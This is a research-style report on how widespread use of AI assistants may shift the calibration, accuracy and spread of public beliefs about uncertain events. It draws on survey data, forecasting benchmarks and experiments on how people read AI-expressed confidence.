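# How mass use of AI assistants affects the calibration of public beliefs about uncertain events

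## What it means for a public to be well calibrated, and how many people ask AI

Public beliefs are well calibrated when the probabilities people assign to events match how often events of that kind happen. Most adults have some view on whether inflation will rise this year or the governing party will lose the next election, and they act on it when they vote, save or plan. For a long time, people formed these views from the news, other people and search engines. Many now also consult AI assistants, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini and the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

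A few systems supply most AI answers, so much of a population may receive similar estimates of the same event. People's beliefs could then move closer to the true frequencies, become more alike, or become overconfident, depending on how good the estimates are and how people use them. These changes can happen together, and the same change can improve beliefs on one measure while worsening them on another.

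### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A person is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound.

Suppose people give a probability of 80% to each of 50 events, and 30 of them happen. Only 60% of the events happened, so these people are overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the events are independent, bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because calibrated forecasters should see about 40 of the 50 happen, give or take three. If there were only five events and three happened, luck could easily explain the same gap, since a calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer happen about one time in four.

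Low probabilities can also be overconfident. Giving 10% to events that happen 30% of the time is overconfident, because 10% is a fairly firm statement that the event will not happen. Probabilities are overconfident when they are too close to 0 or 100%. Someone who gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time is underconfident.

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 60% of the 50 events happen, a person who gave each one a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events to expect. Their forecasts lack resolution, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

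The Brier score covers both qualities. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 as a way to check weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The score splits exactly into three parts:

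Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

To write this in symbols, sort N forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Group k holds n_k forecasts, all at probability f_k, and a fraction o_k of its events happened. Let ō be the fraction that happened over all N events. Then

B = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration error, the squared gap in each group between the probability people stated and how often the events happened. The second is resolution, which grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency. It is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the score. The last term depends only on the events, so forecasters can't change it. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the events happen. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes calibration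 and resolution in its prompt to the language models, as the key components of the Brier score.

Here are four forecasters facing the same 50 events, of which 30 happen:

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% for every event | 0.040 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| 60% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 80% for 25 events (20 happen), 40% for the other 25 (10 happen) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.200 |
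| The same two groups, but at 95% and 20% | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.231 |

The forecaster in the bottom row is clearly overconfident but still gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one who repeats the base rate. So if AI assistants helped people tell likely events from unlikely ones but also made their estimates too extreme, the public could become both more accurate and more overconfident. Its Brier score would then fall even though its calibration had got worse.

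### Individuals, the average belief, and dispersion

The definitions so far apply to one forecaster. For a whole public, we can check the calibration of each person and of the average belief, which is the mean of the probabilities that members of the population give to an event. Dispersion is the variance of people's probabilities for the same event. It does not depend on outcomes, so a population can agree completely and still be wrong.

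To see how an AI assistant could affect these, we need a measure of how far people follow it. The usual one is the advice weight, w, in the rule

new belief = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Someone who starts at 40%, receives an answer of 70% and ends at 50% has moved 10 of the 30 points, so the weight w is one third. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. When the advice equals the person's own estimate, w is undefined, though hearing agreement might well change what the person believes. W is above 1 if people overshoot the advice and below 0 if they move away from it. Whether a high weight is good depends on the quality of the advice.

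Suppose 60 of 100 questions turn out "yes". Half the public gives each question a 90% chance of "yes", and the other half gives each 30%. Everyone then asks the same assistant, which answers 80% each time, and they all move their estimates halfway to 80% (w = 0.5).

| | Before asking | After asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief of the higher half | 90% | 85% |
| Belief of the lower half | 30% | 55% |
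| Calibration error, averaged over individuals | 0.0900 | 0.0325 |
| Average belief | 60% | 70% |
| Calibration error of the average belief | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Dispersion | 0.0900 | 0.0225 |

The typical person is now better calibrated, but the average belief, which was exactly right, is now 10 points too high. Dispersion has dropped to a quarter of what it was. It would have dropped by the same factor, (1 − w)², if the assistant had answered 60% or 5%, so growing agreement is not evidence that beliefs have improved.

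Which of these numbers matters depends on who is relying on the beliefs. A household deciding whether to fix its mortgage rate relies only on its own forecast. Anyone who reads the public's expectations off a poll relies on the average, and can be worse off even though nearly everyone polled has become more sensible. The example is far too simple, because real users differ in how much weight they give to advice, phrase their questions differently, and do not all get the same answer.

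### How many people ask, and how many see an answer unasked

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked American adults about chatbots and news in the last week of August 2026. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reported that 3% get news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share who do so at least sometimes was 15%, up from 9% in 2025. Only 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news. Among those who get news from chatbots, 57% said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

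Many more people use chatbots than get news from them. In February 2026, 24% of US adults used chatbots every day and 51% did not use them, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). The Social Science Research Council reported from the same survey that about four in ten searched for information with chatbots and 13% got news from them. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, compared the 49% who use chatbots with 33% in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) noted that it had previously asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, so the comparison probably understates the growth.

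Estimates of AI use depend a good deal on question wording. A poll by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos found that 8% of US adults used AI at least six days a week in March 2026, a third of Pew's figure for daily use a month earlier. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the Epoch figure had reached 19% by August. Both organisations may have measured what they set out to, but a trend within one poll is a safer guide than the difference between two.

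For other countries, the best series is from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, whose *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), by the report's lead author, Simon, states that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. This rise is presumably based on only six of the nine countries. According to a researcher's online summary, fg-zettelkasten's notes on the *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the survey reached about 2,000 people per country in August and September, and the report gives trends only for the six countries that took part in all three years. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025)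 also gives 24%, which supports the 2025 figure.

In the six countries, 9% used AI for news each week, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. Larger shares used it to research a topic (24%), get advice (20%) or answer factual questions (18%). In a wider survey used in Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% globally used chatbots for news each week, up from 7%. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

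The people who ask AI are not representative of the public. In the same global survey, 17% of the youngest age group used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. So did 19% of people extremely interested in news, compared with 7% of those not very interested. Among chatbot users, 44% trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Simon found that 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, yet only 21% gave more reliable information as a reason for using AI, while 64% cited a faster and easier answer. These trust figures don't directly measure how much weight people give to AI's advice, but they make a weight near zero unlikely among those who choose to ask.

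Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. In Pew's August 2026 survey, 77% of US adults came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year. Eddy noted that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both. Across the countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with an AI search answer in the previous week. People who see a summary don't necessarily read it or believe it. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, put the share of US adults who read them at 60%.

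Asking a chatbot could affect beliefs quite differently from seeing an AI summary at the top of a results page. A person who asks has a question in mind, has chosen the source, and can follow up, while a person who sees a summary may only glance at it. Summaries could still shift the public's average belief if enough people read them. In an invented example, AI answers lie 20 percentage points above the average belief about some event. If 15% of adults ask a chatbot and move halfway toward its answer, the average belief rises by 1.5 points. If 60% read a summary and move a tenth of the way, it rises by another 1.2 points. Counting only chatbot users could therefore miss nearly half of the effect.

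People also mix the two routes. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) tracked people's browsing in the United States and Great Britain and found that between 42% and 47% of sessions with a standalone assistant also included a web search, depending on what counts as a search. Someone's beliefs after such a session may reflect the chatbot, a search summary and an ordinary news page, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed.

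### How often people ask for forecasts

The survey figures above do not separate requests for forecasts from requests for other news, and most news is about events that have already happened. Someone who asks a chatbot what the central bank decided yesterday and someone who asks what it will decide next month may both count as getting news or information.

Elections are a natural place to look for people asking AI for forecasts, but the evidence is thin. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 5,273 US adults, in which 8% were using chatbots to find information about the coming midterms. Checking facts and learning candidates' positions were among the most common purposes. An April poll of 1,000 adults, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), asked about politics in general and found much higher use. About 56%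 said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so a large minority may do so at least occasionally. Neither result shows how many people asked who would win.

Records of real conversations show more directly what people ask AI, because researchers can classify what people typed. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80%. The United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, reports that the share for seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and lists questions about current events among the examples. Forecasts have no separate category, so they could be counted under either seeking information or practical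 guidance.

In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting how often people ask AI for forecasts. They trained classifiers on about 3,000 hand-labelled queries and ran them over more than 1.8 million real prompts from 2023 to 2025. On average, 40% of users' turns sought information, and 60% of the information-seeking queries were "analytical", meaning that an answer needs reasoning or judgement beyond looking up a fact. This class includes predictions, how-to instructions, comparisons and personal advice, and the published totals do not separate them. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough ceiling for forecast requests of about 24% of turns, and the true figure is surely far lower. Political questions of any kind made up only around 2.3% of the information-seeking queries. The prompts also come largely from people who agreed to share their conversations or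 who used a public site for comparing models, and their questions may differ from the general public's.

Nobody can yet say how often the public asks AI what will happen. I would guess that explicit questions about public events are a small share of use, and that forecasts implicit in advice are a much larger share.

Whether to fix a mortgage rate now depends on where interest rates will go, and whether to retrain for another job depends on what will happen to the current one. Ceron and colleagues' annotation guide classifies "Will X happen" as a predictive question and "Should I do X" as a subjective one, so even a separate count of predictive queries would leave out these requests for advice. The answer to such a request may recommend a course of action without stating any probability, and it can still change what the user believes is likely.

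## How accurate and well calibrated AI answers about uncertain events are

Researchers test how well AI models forecast by collecting their probabilities for future events and scoring them once the outcomes are known. By mid-2026 the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as the best human forecasters, and leading models had already overtaken the public. The chatbots most people use are somewhat less accurate than the best systems, and their probabilities are far too confident on some kinds of question.

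### How ForecastBench works

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI models with the public and with superforecasters, people with a record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. As of October 2025, it released 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, all about events that had not happened yet, so the answers couldn't be in a model's training data (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

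Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which software builds from templates and public statistics. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of these asked whether US health authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. The two halves count equally.

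ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions, since easy questions produce low scores. On a market question, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market gave 80% to an event that happened, which scores 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, beating the market by 0.03. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates how hard each one was from how all the forecasters did on it.

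The leaderboard now converts the result to a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100% where higher is better. The formula is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so someone who always answers 50% scores 50.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

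The Institute tested whether it could rule out equal accuracy between AI systems and superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. All are well above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but noisy data could produce the same result even if there were a real gap. The Institute also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The newest models share no questions with those forecasters, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment and on older models that link the two periods.

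Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this frozen baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its complaint has substance, since the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are not the hard judgement calls that decision-makers pay for.

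The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI forecasts with current human ones. A team of ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Metaculus reported that the bot team scored −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in the next comparison, in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the following score was −0.26, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

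Given these results, an old baseline alone is unlikely to explain the parity finding. Good Judgment's remark that the Pros had won all of Metaculus's quarterly contests "by a large margin" also fits 2024 and 2025 much better than 2026. The best individual people may still be ahead, since four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer tournament, compared with nine of the ten in spring.

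### Forecasting or copying the market

Good Judgment's other objection was that the AI systems might simply be repeating market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench gives participants a price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and his co-authors had already found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed market price unchanged. In August 2026 it was a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher than copying the price would have. A stricter analysis of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that none clearly beat it once the test allowed for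 the number of entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have passed the test if it had been the only entry.

The stricter analysis is a little unfair to the entrants. ForecastBench scores them against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price they saw. Some of the 442 may have matched or slightly improved on the information they had. Dominus also warned that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, because a system could reach the same number independently.

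Seeing the market price clearly helps AI models forecast. When ForecastBench ran its own models on identical questions with and without the price, they scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. The lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time, but it pools 30 runs, so current models may do better.

Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system performed as well as the market and relied heavily on market-based trackers in its written reasoning. Good Judgment said superforecasters had consistently beaten the market on such decisions.

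A chatbot can give a good answer about the next interest-rate decision by copying the forecast from a good market. It can't do this for questions that no market covers, such as whether a particular person's job will still exist in three years. The advice questions discussed earlier often depend on forecasts like that, so a high score on market questions is weak evidence of how well a chatbot answers them.

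### How much room chance leaves

Scores in these contests may also be so close because much of the outcome is chance. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because much of the error in those forecasts is irreducible.

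The Brier score shows what this means. Let p be an event's probability given everything anyone could find out beforehand, and let f be the forecast. Then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster's Brier score includes some error because outcomes are uncertain. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster averages 0.24, while someone who says 70% averages 0.25. It would take nearly 400 such questions for that 0.01 gap to reach twice its standard error. Metaculus's spring comparison had 99 questions, and the superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench is based on 57. Samples this small could easily hide real differences in skill.

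The argument's weak point is that nobody observes p, so nobody knows how close today's best forecasters are to the limit. How much someone could find out beforehand also depends on how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) mentions an AI agent that interpreted Amharic election results in Ethiopian government PDFs to answer a single tournament question. De Neufville, who works with the company that built the agent, had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best human forecasters and now thinks it is close.

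The near-ties of 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they would also occur if AI had just reached the human level and was still improving. That is plausible, since the bot team climbed from −20 to about zero in roughly a year. If the next few tournaments also end in ties while the models keep improving, the argument from chance will look much stronger. In either case, even a very capable system is overconfident if it gives a confident answer about a true toss-up.

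### AI against the ordinary public

Most people who consult a chatbot would otherwise rely on their own judgement, so comparing AI with the public matters more here than comparing it with superforecasters. In late 2024 the median public forecast ranked second on the ForecastBench leaderboard, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every AI model. By October 2025 it had fallen to 22nd, but only because better models had joined the leaderboard.

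The median forecast is a demanding standard because it is the middle of the participants' answers to each question, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A typical individual would probably rank lower, and would have more to gain from a good AI forecast than the median's rank suggests. The participants, whom Bastani and colleagues call an "educated public", may also forecast better than the population as a whole.

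But many of the models that overtook the public had market prices in their prompts. The dataset questions came with the current value of the quantity to be forecast, which an ordinary user may not know or think to provide. Many of the questions were also nearly settled. Dominus found that half of the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Sensible answers to such questions earn good scores but show little about how a forecaster handles uncertain events.

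I think the evidence is good enough to say that a leading model with current information forecasts public events better than most people do. It doesn't show how much better a chatbot would do than the same people when given only a one-line question.

### Specially built systems and the default chatbot

The systems at the top of these leaderboards are quite different from a chatbot. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes two of them as of January 2026. Cassi's system broke a question into sub-questions, searched for recent material and filtered it. Several models then made forecasts, and another model reviewed their reasoning and produced the final number. If that number was far from the market price, a model could revise it. xAI's simpler system gave one model search tools, generated eight forecasts and averaged them.

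A chatbot user normally gets one answer from one model. Metaculus roughly approximates this in its bot tournament by giving dozens of ordinary models the same prompt and a news summary. One of these simple bots won in early 2025, but by spring 2026 specialist systems had overtaken them. Only one simple bot, built on GPT-5.1, reached the top 20 of 173 bots that spring, and none reached the top ten.

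Even the simple bots get more guidance than most users give. Their prompt instructs the model to consider how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, describe one scenario that leads to each outcome, and end with a probability.

Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting models. If so, chatbots in late 2026 should forecast about as well as the top systems did that spring, at least when prompted carefully.

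*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven off-the-shelf models before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The models gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw. The Brier score for such forecasts runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and giving all three outcomes equal probability scores 0.667. The models' average scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, with no statistically significant differences between them. In the closest comparison with the betting odds, the best model scored 0.497 and the bookmakers 0.498.

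Web search improved the average score only from 0.535 to 0.512. The models searched in about 85% of the forecasts where they could, though one did so in fewer than half. When search was available, their explanations mentioned betting odds or markets 60 percentage points more often. The models may therefore have matched the bookmakers partly by reading their odds.

The questions in all these tests are only about what will happen, but people often want to know what will happen *if* they or someone else does something. Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them. Experts at the Institute still thought AI was behind superforecasters on these questions, but expected it to improve gradually. Requests for advice about a mortgage or a career change are usually closer to conditional questions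 than to anything on ForecastBench.

### Calibration of the models' own probabilities

Accuracy rankings do not show whether events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concluded that existing AI forecasters often have calibration problems. Cassi, however, told the Forecasting Research Institute that current models' forecasts were already broadly well calibrated, so Cassi's system did not correct them afterwards. Calibration seems to depend heavily on the type of question.

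Schröder and colleagues averaged the seven models' probabilities for World Cup matches, compared them with the results, and found no consistent bias. The averages were miscalibrated in some probability ranges, but not always because they were overconfident. Averaging can hide overconfidence in single models, although it probably made little difference here because the models agreed so closely. Football also makes good calibration relatively easy, because it has a long statistical record and few matches seem almost certain.

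Models did worse on a wider mix of events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi about sport, politics, company news and other subjects. The outcomes came after the models' training data ended, and the prompt told the models to be calibrated. The table compares the models' average confidence in the answer they favoured with how often that answer was right.

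| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning) | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident on average, though Claude Opus 4.5's average overconfidence across 300 questions could be due to chance. It was clearly overconfident when it gave probabilities above 90%, as only 14 of those 20 events happened.

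Nel also published much larger calibration errors, including an average of nearly 40 percentage points for GPT-5.2, but these are probably wrong for most of the models. The prompt asked for the chance of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, even though 60% of the answers turned out to be "no" and the model got about two thirds of them right. It must often have been reporting its confidence in its own answer, even when that answer was "no". Scoring those numbers as the chance of "yes" would make many good forecasts look very bad. The comparison in the table doesn't have this problem.

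The worst overconfidence in recent tests concerned a model's own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine, about 10%. Its Brier score must have been at least 0.26, whereas an estimate of 10% for every problem would have scored 0.09. Although its calibration was very poor, its estimates had useful resolution, because a problem it solved had a higher stated probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time. People who ask an AI agent whether it can finish a difficult job may get similarly overconfident answers.

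Confidence about facts varies just as widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models four-option multiple-choice questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses and reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse. The best two scored 0.103 and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. That model was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact words of well-known texts. The stronger models were slightly underconfident on questions whose answers no model could have known, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk.

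Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, so how well calibrated a person's answers are can depend heavily on which version of an assistant they use. A company that runs its free service on a small, cheap model could give millions of people worse probabilities than its best model would.

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University in which people and four chatbots predicted American football games and Academy Award winners, answered trivia questions and identified drawings. Both the people and the chatbots overestimated how well they would do. When they later estimated how they had done, people lowered their estimates, while the chatbots tended to become more overconfident. The models are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence of how overconfident chatbots are today.

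The tests suggest that default models are most overconfident when they assign near-certainty to one-off events, give exact details from memory, or predict their own success at hard tasks. They do much better on events with a long record of similar cases. Researchers usually ask models for a number, but a user may get only a word such as "likely".

### Errors in answers about the news

People also ask AI about events that have already happened, and wrong answers can distort what they expect next. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published the largest audit of such answers in October 2025. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, such as missing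 sources or sources that did not support the claim, and major accuracy problems in 20%, such as invented details or outdated information.

The 20% figure is the most relevant to beliefs, since an answer with a missing source may still be true. An earlier BBC study, which Bittel also mentions, found significant issues in more than half of the answers it checked. The later audit covered more countries and languages, so its lower rate doesn't by itself show that assistants improved. Both audits tested the assistants available at the time, and neither measured how often readers formed false beliefs.

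Outdated information is a particular danger for forecasts. If an assistant's information predates a candidate's withdrawal, it can reason carefully from the polls and still give that candidate a 40% chance of winning.

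## How users read the AI's confidence and what following it does to their own

A language model's uncertainty about an answer affects a user's beliefs in two steps. The model writes a reply, which may or may not express how likely the answer is to be right, and the user decides how much to believe it. Information about that uncertainty can be lost at either step, so users may be overconfident even when the model is well calibrated.

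### From the model's probability to the reader's belief

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches people. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence to be the probability it computed internally for its most likely answer, such as 46% for answer C. For trivia questions without options, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". People then read the question and the model's written explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

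Steyvers and colleagues found that people's estimates were less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, a difference they call the calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

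Part of the calibration gap may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, including many on which the model was unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone with a fair idea of how often chatbots are right on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident here. The choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, since a general opinion of chatbots doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed.

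In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step, so they understood the wording. Their confidence also rose with length, from a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was, to explanations of 24 to 34 words, to long explanations of typically 64 to 115 words. The extra words didn't help people spot wrong answers. They scored 54% on the discrimination test with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement. An assistant that writes at length by default could therefore make its users more confident for no good reason.

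Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did, such as those for "I am not sure" explanations on questions where the model's confidence was low. In these ratings, the calibration gap was much smaller and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them had no specialist knowledge, so they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. This limitation matters less for forecasts, because someone who lowers an unjustified forecast of 90% to 60% has already improved it, whereas learning that a trivia answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

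### Confidence labels and tone

Nobody in that analysis had used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues came closer to testing one in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. In their study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed.

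The suitable labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call well calibrated, separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Even a calibrated assistant is wrong one time in five when it is 80% sure, so the 20-point gain is probably closer to a ceiling than to what a calibrated chatbot would achieve. Participants also found the AI more useful when it expressed high confidence, which gives companies a commercial reason to make their assistants sound sure.

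A neutral tone can be more persuasive than a very confident one. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate from 0 to 100% how far they believed factual claims or agreed with opinions, before and after reading an AI response. Neutral responses moved them an average of 15.6 points toward the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for assertive ones, which used words such as "undoubtedly", and 10.6 for hedged ones, which used phrases such as "I'm not sure". Responses with more facts, sources and statistics moved them about four points further.

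The neutral responses were in the model's default style, which already lacked hedging words. The tone of an ordinary chatbot answer may therefore be close to the most persuasive one, even though it doesn't express high confidence. Readers seem to take the absence of doubt as a sign that the answer is reliable.

People moved away from the AI's position after about 23% of the hedged responses, compared with 18% of the neutral ones. Some of these moves came from misunderstanding, since participants misread which side the AI was on in about one response in ten. On factual claims the AI was always right, so readers who followed it became more accurate, and the share on the right side of a claim rose from 63% to 80%. Hedging therefore reduced the benefit of a correct answer. The experiment doesn't show how much hedging would have protected people from wrong answers, or whether their final beliefs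 were well calibrated.

### Picking up the AI's level of certainty

An AI's confidence can also affect judgments people later make alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved, and feedback only partly reduced it.

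*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found a case where the same tendency helped. In its experiment, 300 beginners estimated the probability that the white blood cell in each image was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. After some training, they practised on 100 images and saw an AI's prediction after each one. The AI, an image classifier, was right about 94% of the time. Some participants saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Others saw a corrected version, with most values close to 0 or 100%, and a comparison group saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Everyone then took a test without the AI.

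Calibration improved only among those who had seen the overcautious probabilities. Their calibration error, the same quantity as in the Brier score, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. Accuracy rose slightly in all the groups, by similar amounts, so the better-calibrated participants had become less certain overall rather than learning which images to doubt more.

That was enough because they had started out far too certain. They classified about 70% of the images correctly, yet almost half of their estimates were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The classifier's cautious estimates fit their accuracy much better than its own. This caution came from training the classifier to predict averaged human probability judgments, not from an attempt to mislead them. The paper opposes covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty and suggests that designers keep the accurate probability available alongside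 any softened version.

This result implies a problem for very accurate AI systems, whose calibrated probabilities should be close to 0 or 100%. A user who picks up that level of certainty and applies it to unaided judgments will be overconfident. In this experiment, however, the corrected and very certain display left people about as overconfident as they had been before. The experiment used images and took place in one session, so it is only indirect evidence about what months of chatbot use would do.

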